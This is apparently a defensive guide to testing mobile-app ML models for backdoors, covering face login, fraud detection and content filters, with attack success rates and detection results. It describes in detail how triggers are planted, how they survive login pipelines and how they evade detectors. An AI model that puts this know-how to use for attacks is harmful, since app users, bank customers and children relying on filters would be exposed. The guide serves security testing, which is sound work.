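TrojAI left out backdoors in the model's architecture, on the grounds that a buyer can find them by checking the network's definition. Its detection rates therefore do not apply to DeepPayload or ShadowLogic. A detector that works well on older attacks can also still miss new ones. Neural Cleanse, for example, failed to detect BadBone.

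### The theoretical limit

Some backdoors may be impossible for any detector to find in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for two situations.

In one, the tester can only query the model. The attacker adds a check for a valid digital signature hidden in small details of the input. Anyone with the private key can adjust an input to carry a signature, but without the key, no efficient test can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. It does not cover a tester who opens the model file, where the added check may be visible.

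The other proof covers a tester who can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to two simple kinds of network with a layer of random numbers that training does not change. The attacker draws those numbers from a doctored source. To tell them from numbers drawn normally, the tester would have to solve a problem that researchers believe no efficient method can solve (continuous learning with errors for one kind of network, and sparse principal component analysis for the other).

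Under these assumptions, no efficient detector can work on every type of model. The proofs do not establish that an attacker can hide a backdoor this well in a network such as MobileNet, whose layers are all trained. A tester who has a trusted copy can still notice that a file differs from it. Reese and colleagues list cryptographically secure backdoors among the attacks that still need a defence.

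A later paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), shows that a backdoor can sometimes be removed without being detected. The method avoids giving the model the attacker's input. Suppose the right answer is always twice the input, and a backdoored model gives a wrong answer only for 5. To get the answer for 5, the user picks a random number, say 37, and runs the model on 42 (5 + 37) and on 37. The outputs are 84 and 74, and the difference between them is 10, the right answer for 5.

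The method works because the correct answers follow a simple rule. The paper's proofs cover linear and polynomial rules and another class of mathematically regular functions. Nobody has shown that the correct answers for a task like recognizing cats in photos follow such a rule, so the method doesn't yet offer a way to clean an image classifier in an app.

### Removing a backdoor

If a search finds a trigger, the developer can try to repair the model, for example by pruning, which switches off the neurons that respond most strongly to the recovered trigger. In the road-sign model, Wang and colleagues had to switch off about 30% of the neurons in one layer to stop the attack, and accuracy fell by 5 points. Pruning a different layer worked better. In all four BadNets models, it reduced the attack success rate to below 1%, and accuracy fell by less than 0.8 points.

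A developer who knows only the recovered trigger can also wrongly conclude that pruning has largely removed the backdoor. In a face model whose backdoor targeted particular neurons, pruning cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

The other option is retraining. Wang and colleagues took a sample of the original training pictures, added the recovered trigger to a fifth of them and kept the correct labels, so that the models learned to ignore the trigger. For comparison, they retrained the models on clean pictures alone. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate with the real trigger.

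| Model | Before | Retrained with the recovered trigger | Retrained on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 96.51% / 97.40% | 92.91% / 0.14% | 92.02% / 95.69% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.50% / 97.20% | 97.90% / 6.70% | 97.80% / 95.10% |
| Faces, 65 people | 95.69% / 97.03% | 97.38% / 6.09% | 97.69% / 93.30% |
| Faces, 2,622 people, backdoor in particular neurons | 70.80% / 99.90% | 79.20% / 3.70% | 79.50% / 10.91% |

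Retraining on clean pictures barely affected the first three backdoors, but it removed the trained backdoor in Ring and Divyanshu's small person detector. Its effect therefore depends on the model and the attack, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't rely on it.

Even with the better method, the trigger still works 6.7% of the time, which gives it a 50% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. The model may also have other triggers. When Wang and colleagues put nine triggers for the same category into one model, a single round of searching and retraining dealt with only one, and it took three rounds to bring all nine below a 5% success rate. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved and that a repaired model may keep some of its weaknesses.

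Repair is also awkward for an app because the developer needs an editable version of the model and suitable training pictures, and has to convert the result again and repeat every test on the new file. A replacement from a trusted source avoids these problems if it does not derive from the same suspect original. If no replacement is available, the developer should withdraw the model while training a new one from a source they can check.

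## Testing face recognition models

A face recognition model in an app usually has no fixed categories, because the app's users were not in its training data. The model turns each face into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the app compares that list with the one it stored for the account holder. A backdoor can make the embeddings of two different people match, so the tester has to look for false matches instead of wrong labels.

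### How face login works

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, describe a typical sequence. A detector finds the face and landmarks such as the eyes. An alignment step rotates and crops the picture so that the eyes are always in the same place. A liveness model rejects printed photos and screens, and an embedding model turns the remaining face into 512 numbers. The app then compares this embedding, a, with the stored one, b:

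similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. The app accepts the user if the similarity reaches a set threshold. When both lengths are 1, the squared distance between the embeddings is 2 − 2 × similarity, so a higher similarity means a shorter distance.

Suppose that embeddings have only three numbers, the owner's stored embedding is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the threshold is 0.6.

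| Person at login | Embedding | Similarity | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | 0.28 | Accepted |
| Stranger | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 | 1.02 | Rejected |
| Stranger who resembles the owner | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | 0.74 | 0.72 | Accepted |

The last row is a false acceptance, in which the app accepts one person as another. The false acceptance rate is the share of comparisons between different people that end this way. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but locks out more genuine users. On one public test set, MobileFaceNet, a model designed for phones, rejected 7.3% of genuine matches at a false acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000, and 15.3% at 1 in 10,000.

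### The face login demonstration

Li and colleagues backdoored a face authentication app using the branch that DeepPayload adds to a model. They set the target output to the owner's embedding, which an attacker can get by running the extracted model on a photo of the owner. The model then outputs that embedding for anyone who shows the trigger. Their screenshots show the app identifying a person with a handwritten sign as someone else.

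The paper gives no success rate for this app. In a separate test on users' photos, the detector recognised the handwritten trigger more often in portraits (72.4%) than in photos overall.

The attacker needs the model, a way to replace the model file on the device that checks the face, and a photo of the owner that produces an embedding close enough to the stored one. The backdoor branch holds a single embedding, so it gives access to only one person's account.

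Replacing the model file is the hardest part of the attack. Someone who can change an app's private files on another person's phone may have easier options, such as overwriting the stored embedding. An attacker who owns the phone doesn't need a trigger, because the app doesn't have to work normally for anyone else. A trigger is most useful on a shared device, such as a tablet that checks staff attendance, or in a model that reaches many users through a supplier.

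This attack does not apply to a phone's built-in face unlock. When an app uses face unlock, the operating system checks the user and returns the result, and the face model is not in the app's package. Li and colleagues note that some apps use their own model for flexibility and compatibility. A tester should find out which kind of check the app uses before planning the tests below.

### Triggers that people wear or hold

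In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) tested one real pair of reading glasses and one real pair of sunglasses. They photographed five people from five angles wearing each pair. They then tested each person's photos on a model whose training data included digitally edited photos and real photos of only the other four people wearing the glasses.

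After the researchers added 40 altered photos to the training data, the sunglasses activated the backdoor in every photo of two people. For the other three, they still failed in some photos after 200. The reading glasses worked less well, but after 80 altered photos they activated the backdoor from at least one of the five angles for everyone. A different pair of glasses never activated it, so testing a model with one pair of sunglasses doesn't rule out a backdoor that responds to another pair.

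*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, by Wenger and colleagues, used seven objects as triggers and 3,205 photos of ten volunteers. A quarter of the training photos contained the trigger. The table gives the range of average results across three network designs and the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse detected.

| Object | Attack success rate | Detected by Neural Cleanse |
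|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 96–100% | 60% |
| Sunglasses | 94–100% | 10% |
| Two temporary face tattoos | 95–99% | 0% |
| White tape | 81–98% | 30% |
| Bandana | 98–99% | 0% |
| Earrings | 58–85% | Not tested |

Earrings did badly because of their position. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved them onto the face, the success rate rose from 69% to 99%. Moving sunglasses off the face lowered it from 99% to 81%. Models trained on photos with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas also responded to real ones, so edited photos may be an easy way for a tester to screen many objects before photographing people with them.

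Both studies used models that choose from a fixed list of people. In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found that attacks designed for such models perform poorly on embedding models, and changed the training loss to make the attacks work. Le Roux and colleagues later backdoored embedding models by altering only the training photos and their labels. With one phone-sized model, the attack still worked at least 99.5% of the time when they altered 0.05% of the training photos, but it failed at 0.01%.

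Some triggers involve no separate object. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes an attack that uses subtle make-up. *FIDA* (2026) uses make-up or eyebrow shape, but acknowledges that this alone does not show that the attack works outside digital images. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) changes a model's weights so that the model makes mistakes only on specific people. Handing accessories to volunteers would not reveal that backdoor unless the volunteers included one of those people.

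### Whether a backdoor survives the whole login process

A trigger that fools one model in a pipeline may not get past the others. Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two liveness models and five embedding models into 20 pipelines, and put a backdoor in one model at a time. They tested 2,048 photos of 256 people, which gave nearly 2.1 million pairs of photos of different people.

In the main scenario, an accomplice enrols while showing the trigger, and the attacker later shows the same trigger to log in as the accomplice. The final column below is the product of the three before it. It measures one login after the accomplice has enrolled, and the enrolment must also pass the same checks. All the triggers in the table were added to photos digitally, and all the results come from one pipeline.

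| Model with the backdoor | Trigger | Face detected | Passed as live | Matched a different person | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, misplaces landmarks | Square patch | 99.5% | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Detector, misplaces landmarks | Stripes over the face | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Liveness model | Square patch | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Liveness model | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
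| Liveness model | Stripes over the face | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Embedding model | Square patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Embedding model | Stripes over the face | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| None | Specially designed mask | 97.6% | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% |

The liveness check stopped about 80% of faces with the square patch, and the backdoored embedding model matched almost all the rest. A tester who examines only the embedding model would therefore overestimate how often this attack succeeds, while one who tests only complete logins could miss the backdoor.

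The table also shows why every test needs a clean model for comparison. The embedding model in the three liveness rows was clean, yet it matched different people in 62.5% of pairs with the digital glasses and 89.6% with the stripes. These triggers seem to hide or distort so much of the face that even a clean model mistakes one person for another. With the square patch, the clean model matched 2.9% of pairs and the backdoored model matched 97.8%. The backdoor explains this difference, although the two patches differed somewhat in size.

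The mask in the last row comes from *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024), which argues that attackers can rarely alter a face model's training data because they usually don't know the system. This argument is weaker when an app uses a model or photo collection from an outside supplier.

Results with real objects were less consistent. Le Roux and colleagues trained an embedding model to respond to a beige sticky note, then photographed ten people holding one in front of a webcam. About 70% of attempts succeeded when both photos were from the same day, but only about 20% when they were from different days. The trigger also failed when a hand covered two or more edges of the note, or when squeezing the note made its lighting uneven. People normally enrol and log in on different days, so 20% is the more realistic figure. At that rate, at least one of three independent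 attempts would succeed about 49% of the time.

An attacker without an accomplice would want a trigger that matches everyone. Le Roux and colleagues achieved at most 15.2% with such backdoors. A simplified calculation suggests why. If different people's embeddings were all at right angles to each other, the squares of any one embedding's similarities to them would add up to at most 1. At a threshold of 0.6, each match would contribute at least 0.36 to that total, so one embedding could match at most two people.

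The limit does not apply to a model that takes two photos and directly decides whether they show the same person. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a "master key" backdoor in such a model. The backdoored model accepted one chosen person's face as a match for anyone else's more than 90% of the time. A tester therefore needs to know which design the app uses.

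### Why standard evaluation misses the backdoor

Developers measure false acceptance on pairs of ordinary faces. The accomplice attack needs the trigger in both photos, and a test set is even less likely to contain such a pair than a single photo with the trigger. Le Roux and colleagues found that their backdoored models and the originals had nearly the same error rates on clean photos.

The detailed results do show some changes, but in both directions. At a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000, adding a backdoor with the square patch raised MobileFaceNet's false rejection rate from 15.3% to 20.1% and lowered that of another model, GhostFaceNetV2, from 30.7% to 26.3%. The backdoored versions had extra training, which could cause either change, so neither change would identify a backdoor.

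One successful impostor doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. A test with 20,000 independent pairs and a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000 should produce two false acceptances on average, and will produce three or more about 32% of the time by chance. The impostor may also have exploited an ordinary weakness. *Ghost Attack* (2026) uses a reflection between the face and the camera to fool both face recognition and spoof detection, without altering any model.

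### Comparing embeddings

If a trusted copy of the model exists, the tester should run it and the app's model on the same aligned photos, then calculate the similarity between the two embeddings of each photo. The similarity should be close to 1, and comparing the trusted copy with clean conversions of it shows how much variation is normal. If the two embeddings of a photo differ far more than those of the other photos, the tester should investigate that photo, even if the login result stays the same.

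If the only clean model available was trained separately from the suspect model, their embeddings are not directly comparable, because the two models can represent the same face with different numbers. The tester can instead compare the similarity scores the models give the same pair of photos. Suppose two volunteers hold the same note. If the clean model gives their photos a similarity of 0.12 and the suspect model gives 0.91, the suspect model is probably responding to the note. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024) develops a related method that translates embeddings between models. Le Roux and colleagues expect the method to work on the accomplice attack but did not test it there, and they note that at least one of the models must be clean.

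The tester can also look for different people with nearly identical embeddings, after removing duplicate photos and failed crops, which can also produce identical embeddings. One photo each of 1,000 people gives 499,500 pairs to compare. At a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000, about 50 pairs should match by chance, mostly just above the threshold and involving many different people. If a DeepPayload branch activated by mistake on 1.7% of the photos, the rate estimated earlier for one image classifier, 17 people would get exactly the same embedding, producing 136 pairs with a similarity of 1.

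### Varying what people wear and hold

The tester also has to try likely triggers:

1. Photograph each volunteer with nothing added, then with each object in turn. Include glasses, sunglasses, a mask, a scarf, stickers, make-up, a handwritten sign, a sticky note and an icon on a phone screen.
2. Pass the same object from person to person, because a similar one may not work.
3. Compare each person with an object to everyone's ordinary photo, then to everyone else with the same object. The first comparison can reveal a backdoor that targets an enrolled volunteer, and the second can reveal the accomplice attack.
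4. Run a clean model on the same photos to see which matches come from the object hiding the face.

Checking only for completed logins can miss a DeepPayload backdoor. If its target is someone outside the test group, the app will reject every volunteer with the trigger, but their embeddings will still be identical, which the second comparison in step 3 will show. It is best to take the first set of photos on one day in the same light, because the sticky note worked much more often under those conditions. A second session on another day shows how well any suspicious object works in realistic use.

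### Testing liveness detection separately

Liveness detection is usually a separate model and can have its own backdoor. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) notes that research on such backdoors is limited. Le Roux and colleagues tested backdoored liveness models on their own and found that they accepted 99.9% to 100% of fake faces with the trigger. Their error rates on ordinary inputs were 2.0% to 5.5%, compared with 2.8% and 4.5% for the two clean models.

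The tester should show the liveness model real people, printed photos and videos on a screen, each with and without the objects, and record its score directly. If a fake passes only with one particular object, the model may be backdoored. The printed photos should include some of the account holder, because an attacker can use such a photo to get past a backdoored liveness model, and a clean embedding model can then match it to the owner.

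With the square patch, the accomplice attack succeeded only 1.2% of the time because the clean embedding model still distinguished between people. That rate does not measure the risk from a printed photo of the owner, which would avoid this obstacle. If the patch did not interfere with recognition, about 42% of attempts with such a photo would succeed (0.993 × 0.433 × 0.967; the last number is the share of genuine matches that the embedding model accepted on clean photos).

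Testing the detector is simpler and requires recording where it places the eyes and other landmarks with and without each object. The backdoors that misplaced landmarks typically put them about ten times as far from the reference positions as normal.

### How many trials a claim needs

The earlier formula for limiting the false activation rate, (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, also works here if q is the share of trials that end in a false acceptance. Solving for n gives the number of trials, all without a false acceptance, needed to support each claim with 95% confidence.

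| Claim | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| This object works less than 70% of the time | 3 |
| This object works less than 20% of the time | 14 |
| This object works less than 5% of the time | 59 |
| This object works less than 1% of the time | 299 |
| The ordinary false acceptance rate is below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

Each of the first four claims applies only to the object tested, so trying 30 objects 14 times each takes 420 trials and still leaves every other object untested. The trials should use different people, since ten photos of the same pair are not ten independent trials.

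If the ordinary false acceptance rate is 1 in 10,000, there is about a 4% chance of at least one false acceptance in those 420 trials. If one occurs, the tester should repeat the trial with the same object and two different people. The chance that any of the 30 objects produces two or more false acceptances in its 14 trials is about 1 in 37,000. This assumes that the object does not make faces harder to tell apart, which is why the tester has to run the same photos through the clean model.

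### Searching for a trigger without fixed classes

Neural Cleanse searches for a small trigger for each category, but an embedding model has no categories. During training, the model usually has an extra final layer with one output for each person in the training data. The version in the app normally lacks this layer, but if the supplier still has it, a tester can run the search on each output, which could mean thousands of searches.

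If the tester suspects a particular target, such as an administrator's account, the search can look for a small change that brings everyone's embedding close to that person's. Without a suspected target, it can look for a change that brings different people's embeddings close to each other. With the mask m from Neural Cleanse and x′ for a photo with the change applied, the search would minimise:

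λ × |m| − average similarity between f(x′ᵢ) and f(x′ⱼ), over pairs of different people i and j

This search would suit both a fixed target embedding and the accomplice attack, because in both, people with the trigger end up close together. It is a proposed adaptation, and its detection rate has not been measured. A successful search would not prove that the model has a backdoor, since the specially designed mask made clean models match different people 97.1% of the time. The tester would need to run the same search on clean models and check whether the suspect model needs an unusually small change. The search would also miss a DeepPayload branch, because the branch provides no gradient to follow.

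*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) proposes a method for detecting natural triggers, such as a particular pair of sunglasses. Searching only for objects that people could wear suits a camera-based login better than searching for any pixel pattern, but it would miss a faint digital trigger in an app that also accepts uploaded photos.

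## Testing fraud detection models

Seven of the 54 apps that Li and colleagues altered with DeepPayload were in Google Play's Finance category, including a payment app with more than 100 million downloads. The branch they added to each model accepts only images with three colour channels, so each model must have taken pictures as its input. A model that scores payments takes a row of numbers and categories, so these seven apps don't show that DeepPayload defeats fraud checks. Li and colleagues don't say what the model in each finance app does, but it might read bank cards, compare faces or scan documents.

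The experiment therefore shows that an outsider could replace image models in finance apps, but not that anyone got a fraudulent payment past a transaction model. The attack failed on eight other apps because their models took different inputs, such as speech or text. Li and colleagues expected the attack to be easy to adapt to these inputs, but did not report testing this.

### Which fraud checks run on the phone

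Checks that use the camera often run at least partly in the app. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) describes Boxer, a card-scanning system that runs partly in the app and partly on a server. It reads the card number, looks for signs that the camera is pointed at a screen instead of a real card, and checks for tampering. Testers can apply the methods already described to image models like these, for example by placing likely trigger objects beside genuine and fake cards.

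iPhones also use information about the user's Apple ID, device and location to produce fraud assessments for some cards, according to an Apple notice quoted by 9to5Mac. Apple says it may also receive information about device settings and use patterns for the same purpose.

A server usually scores the payment itself. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) describes a payment company's two-stage system. The first stage has about 100 milliseconds to block a suspicious payment. The second compares payments with the cardholder's earlier ones and sends alerts to investigators. A phone normally lacks much of this history. The tester should find out where each model runs and how the server uses its output, because a backdoor in a phone's model matters much less if the server treats that output as one signal among many.

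### Triggers in transaction data

In a transaction model, the trigger is an unusual value or combination of values, and the target output is usually "legitimate". A fraudster can choose the amount, merchant and time of a payment, and someone who owns the phone can change its settings. Other fields are harder to control. For example, a fraudster can change the count of a card's payments over the past 24 hours only by making more payments, and can't change the age of an account.

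Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, tested two kinds of trigger. The first puts a value outside the normal range into one or more fields:

trigger value = maximum + 0.1 × (maximum − minimum)

If amounts in the training data run from 0 to 1,000, the trigger is 1,100. This value is easy to spot, and preparing the data may remove it. For instance, Nguyen and colleagues limit amounts to between 0 and 1,000, so their model would receive 1,100 as 1,000.

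The second kind of trigger sets three fields to their most common values. No clean row in the researchers' data contained all three values together, but a check that looks at one field at a time would not find this trigger.

A trigger can also add to the existing values instead of replacing them, a distinction that *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) makes in its work on network intrusion detection. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, extended this method to categories by turning each one into a number based on how often it occurs:

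number = (count of the most common category − count of this category) ÷ (count of the most common category − 1)

Suppose 50 purchases are groceries, 30 are fuel and 20 are travel, and these categories are represented by the numbers 0, 0.41 and 0.61. A trigger that adds 0.4 turns groceries into fuel, because 0.4 is closest to 0.41. It turns fuel into travel, because 0.81 is above the maximum and becomes 0.61. The same trigger therefore leaves different values in different rows.

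Some models read a series of payments, and *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes triggers that are patterns in the series. A test that changes one payment at a time could miss them.

### Experiments on loan and card data

Pleiter and colleagues trained backdoors into models using data sets that included one on 589,000 loans. They tested three neural networks designed for data in tables, another type of network called DeepFM, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. XGBoost is important because banks often prefer decision trees, whose results are easier to explain to regulators.

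Most attacks had a success rate near 100% when the researchers altered at most 3% of the training rows, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The three-field trigger was less reliable on DeepFM with the loan data, working 81% to 99% of the time in five runs. In another test, the researchers altered only rows that already had the target label, without changing the labels. This often worked, but it required about twice as many altered rows on the loan data. In principle, a fraudster could add such rows to a bank's training data by making payments that nobody reports, although 3% of 589,000 rows is nearly 18,000.

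Tajalli and colleagues used a public set of 284,807 card payments, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. These are their results with 1% of the training rows altered:

| Model | Accuracy without a backdoor | Clean accuracy, target "fraud" | Attack success rate, target "fraud" | Attack success rate, target "legitimate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 99.95% | 99.95% | 99.99% | 99.86% |
| SAINT | 99.94% | 99.95% | 99.90% | 99.87% |
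| TabNet | 99.87% | 99.93% | 99.71% | 99.98% |
| XGBoost | 99.95% | 99.96% | 99.93% | 99.87% |

The last column shows the result a fraudster wants, but it is the weakest evidence in the table because the published formula for the success rate does not exclude payments that were legitimate before the researchers added the trigger. A model without a backdoor would classify about 99.8% of ordinary payments as legitimate. A useful test would add the trigger only to fraudulent payments that the model normally catches.

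The results in the "fraud" column are much more convincing, because an untouched model rarely gives that answer. They show that a backdoor could block genuine payments. On more balanced data from a bank's marketing campaign, with 2% of rows altered, the attack worked 88% to 100% of the time whichever of the two answers it targeted, so there is no general reason to expect it to fail when the target is "legitimate".

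Tajalli and colleagues also trained a model on the altered card data with Vertex AI, Google's commercial machine-learning service. The model labeled 100% of transactions containing the trigger as fraud, and the service gave no warning.

### What the detectors found

Neural Cleanse detected none of the card-data backdoors that Tajalli and colleagues tested, but this is little evidence of how well they were hidden. As explained earlier, its anomaly index is always about 0.67 for a model with two outputs, and the published scores for clean and backdoored card models were all between 0.66 and 0.69. Another detector, Beatrix, probably had the same problem, because it gave two of the three card models a score of −0.3938, the natural logarithm of 0.6745.

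Other methods examine the training data. Spectral Signatures looks for rows that produce unusual internal values in the model. It was the most effective defence that Pleiter and colleagues tried, but an attacker who knew about it could usually avoid detection by choosing values common among rows with the target label. In tests by Tajalli and colleagues, it failed in more than 75% of cases. Isolation Forest, a general tool for finding unusual rows, found none of the 520 altered rows in a census dataset.

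Attempts to remove the backdoor had mixed results. Pruning followed by retraining cut the backdoor's success rate on card data to 0.15% in FT-Transformer, but left it at 91.49% in SAINT. Retraining on data whose patterns had changed, as a bank might do when customers' habits change, reduced the rate to 19.38% in a TabNet model of the census data and left it at 99.43% in a SAINT model. Regular retraining may weaken a backdoor, but a bank can't rely on it to remove one.

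### Why approved fraud stays hidden

A bank often learns that a payment was fraudulent only after approving it. In the system that Nguyen and colleagues studied, only about 1% of fraudulent cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most were blocked within a week to ten days, but some cardholders reported fraud weeks later.

Some fraud never gets the right label. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that investigators can check only some alerts and that many customers rarely read their card statements. A backdoor makes this worse because an approved payment produces no alert. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system in which one of two classifiers learns from investigators' decisions about alerts. That classifier would get no correction for a fraud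 that the backdoor approved.

Suppose a bank processes one million payments, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are fraudulent. Its clean model catches 800 of the frauds, a recall of 80%, and wrongly flags 500 legitimate payments. Suppose also that 20 of the frauds contain a trigger that always makes the backdoored model miss them. The clean model would catch 16 of these, so the backdoored model catches 784 frauds in total.

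| | Clean model | Backdoored model, all frauds labelled | Backdoored model, triggered frauds labelled legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known frauds | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 |
| Frauds caught | 800 | 784 | 784 |
| Recall | 80.0% | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.9300% | 99.9284% | 99.9304% |

Even with perfect labels, accuracy falls by only 0.0016 percentage points. A model that approved every payment would be 99.9% accurate. The 1.6-point fall in recall is also hard to notice, because recall would typically differ by about 1.8 points between two similar months by chance alone. If the triggered frauds are never labeled as fraud, measured recall does not change and measured accuracy rises slightly.

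Measuring recall by the value of payments can reveal more than measuring it by their number. If the triggered frauds are worth €5,000 each and the others €100, recall by value falls from 80% to about 40%. The bank can see this drop only if it knows the triggered payments were fraudulent.

### Comparing decisions on past payments

If a trusted copy exists, the tester should run it and the suspect model on the same past payments. This comparison needs no fraud labels, so late fraud reports don't affect it. The tester must give both models the information available at the time of each payment, including the totals and averages calculated then.

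In the example, the trusted copy flags 1,300 payments, and the suspect model flags 1,284 of those and no others. The tester can look for values that the remaining 16 share. This works only if someone has already used the trigger and the trusted copy doesn't contain the same backdoor.

Of the million payments on which the models' decisions match, only the 1,300 flagged ones can reveal a false activation. If the backdoor activates by mistake on a payment that the trusted copy already approves, the decision stays the same. The upper limit from the earlier formula is therefore 3 ÷ 1,300, or about 0.23%, instead of 3 in a million. Comparing the models' scores as well as their decisions makes more of the payments useful. For example, many approved payments with exactly the same score could be a sign of an added branch.

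### Searching the fields an attacker controls

The next test starts with known frauds that the model catches. The tester changes one field at a time, using common values, rare values and values just outside the normal range, then changes several fields together. The altered records should go through the same data preparation as real payments.

Suppose that an attacker controls ten fields and the tester tries 20 values for each on 50 frauds. At one millisecond per prediction, the work grows quickly:

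| Fields changed together | Predictions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| Two | 900,000 | 15 minutes |
| Three | 48 million | 13 hours |

Twenty values may not include an exact amount such as €417.93, but trying every amount up to €1,000 on the same 50 frauds would take only about 83 minutes. A trigger that requires an exact combination of several fields could still take too long to find. The tester should also add fixed amounts to the original values and subtract them, because a CatBack trigger changes different rows to different values.

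For larger combinations, the tester can adapt DeBackdoor's query-only search to look for one small change that gets many known frauds approved. The search should favor changes to few fields and use only values that a fraudster could produce. As with image models, it may miss an added branch that responds only to a precise trigger.

Testers need to compare every result with that of a clean model trained for the same task, because changing one important field can legitimately alter many answers. Pleiter and colleagues found that a single value of a loan's "sub_grade" field pushed more than 90% of a clean model's answers into one category. A backdoor is more likely if the changed field should hardly matter, or if the change makes the suspect model approve far more caught frauds than the clean one does, such as 92% compared with 6%.

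If a model performs several tasks, the tester should run these searches on the fraud decision, because a backdoor may affect only that task. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) describes such a backdoor for a model that decides whether a transaction needs review. The attacker also trains the model on examples from other tasks that contain the trigger but have correct labels, so that the trigger has no effect on those tasks.

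### Reviewing approvals and adding a second check

Investigators should also review a random sample of approved payments, ideally several weeks later, when most reports have arrived. This estimates how much fraud the model misses, but is a poor way to find a rare backdoor. In the example, a sample of 10,000 approvals has only an 18% chance of including at least one of the 20 triggered frauds. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of about 139,000.

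A second model can make the review more efficient. If the 10,000 approvals it scored as riskiest included half of the 20 triggered frauds, reviewing those approvals would find ten triggered frauds. The second model must be trained on different data, because using a different type of model is not enough. Tajalli and colleagues designed their trigger using TabNet, and it also worked on an XGBoost model trained on the altered data.

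The second model could also examine what happens after a payment. Nguyen and colleagues found that using a card's next few payments improved fraud detection. More than 90% of the accounts had at least one further payment within a day of the first fraud. They did not test backdoors, and a fraudster could put the trigger in the later payments too.

A fixed rule on the server does not depend on training data. If the server requires another check for every payment above €500, whatever the model's score, 20 triggered payments of €500 or less can cost at most €10,000 without facing that check.

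## Testing content filters

Content filters on phones block adult images in parental control apps, warn about nudity in messaging apps, flag abusive messages, and compare pictures with a list of known illegal images. A backdoor can make a filter miss content it should catch or flag content it was never meant to look for.

### Which filters run on the phone

Apple's Communication Safety checks photos and videos on a child's device and blurs those that seem to contain nudity or, from iOS 27, gore and violence. According to Apple, it covers Messages, AirDrop, FaceTime, shared albums and pictures the child shares through some other apps. It is on by default for under-18s, and adults can turn on a similar warning. On Android, Google Messages offers nudity warnings, which are on by default for teenagers and supervised children. These warnings use SafetyCore, a system service that classifies a picture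 only when an app sends a request. Neither company receives the picture or the result, unless a child chooses to report a sender to Apple.

These models come with the phone's system software, so repackaging an app does not replace them. An app that includes its own filter is more exposed. To find out which kind an app has, a tester can take the phone offline, give the filter new material and see whether the filter still works. The same test works for text filters.

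The phone makers' filters may soon handle many more pictures. The Home Office's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* (June 2026) notes that Apple's nudity detection does not cover the camera, search or other companies' messaging services. In September, the British government said it would prepare a law requiring default blocking across the whole device (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, 2026).

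Matching against known illegal images has mostly taken place on servers. Apple announced a plan in 2021 to do it on iPhones but abandoned the plan in December 2022, according to MacRumors' *Apple Expanding iPhone's Communication Safety Feature to More Countries* (2023).

### Who would want each fault

Someone who sends nude pictures to children would want the filter to pass any picture with a particular sticker in it. This attacker controls the picture but has to get the altered model onto the child's phone. A teenager trying to get around a parental control app already has the phone but may not control the pictures that arrive.

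A government agency searching for a person, or a censor looking for a political image, would want the filter to flag extra material, and could be well placed to arrange this if it supplies the model or the list of images. *Outside Looking In* (2022), a report on moderating encrypted services, cites some evidence that actors in China may be using on-device scanning to censor political material.

How far the second kind of harm can go depends on what the filter does with its result. A filter that reports matches could reveal where a person is, while one that only blurs pictures could hide a political image from the user but could not reveal anyone's location.

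### Filters that let marked material through

One of the apps that Li and colleagues altered with DeepPayload was a parental control app with more than 500,000 downloads. They name adult content filtering as a typical use of models in apps like those they attacked. But they don't say what the model in this app does, and none of their three demonstrations involved a content filter, so they did not show an adult image getting past one. Such a bypass is plausible because an image filter, like the five image classifiers they tested, takes a picture and returns scores.

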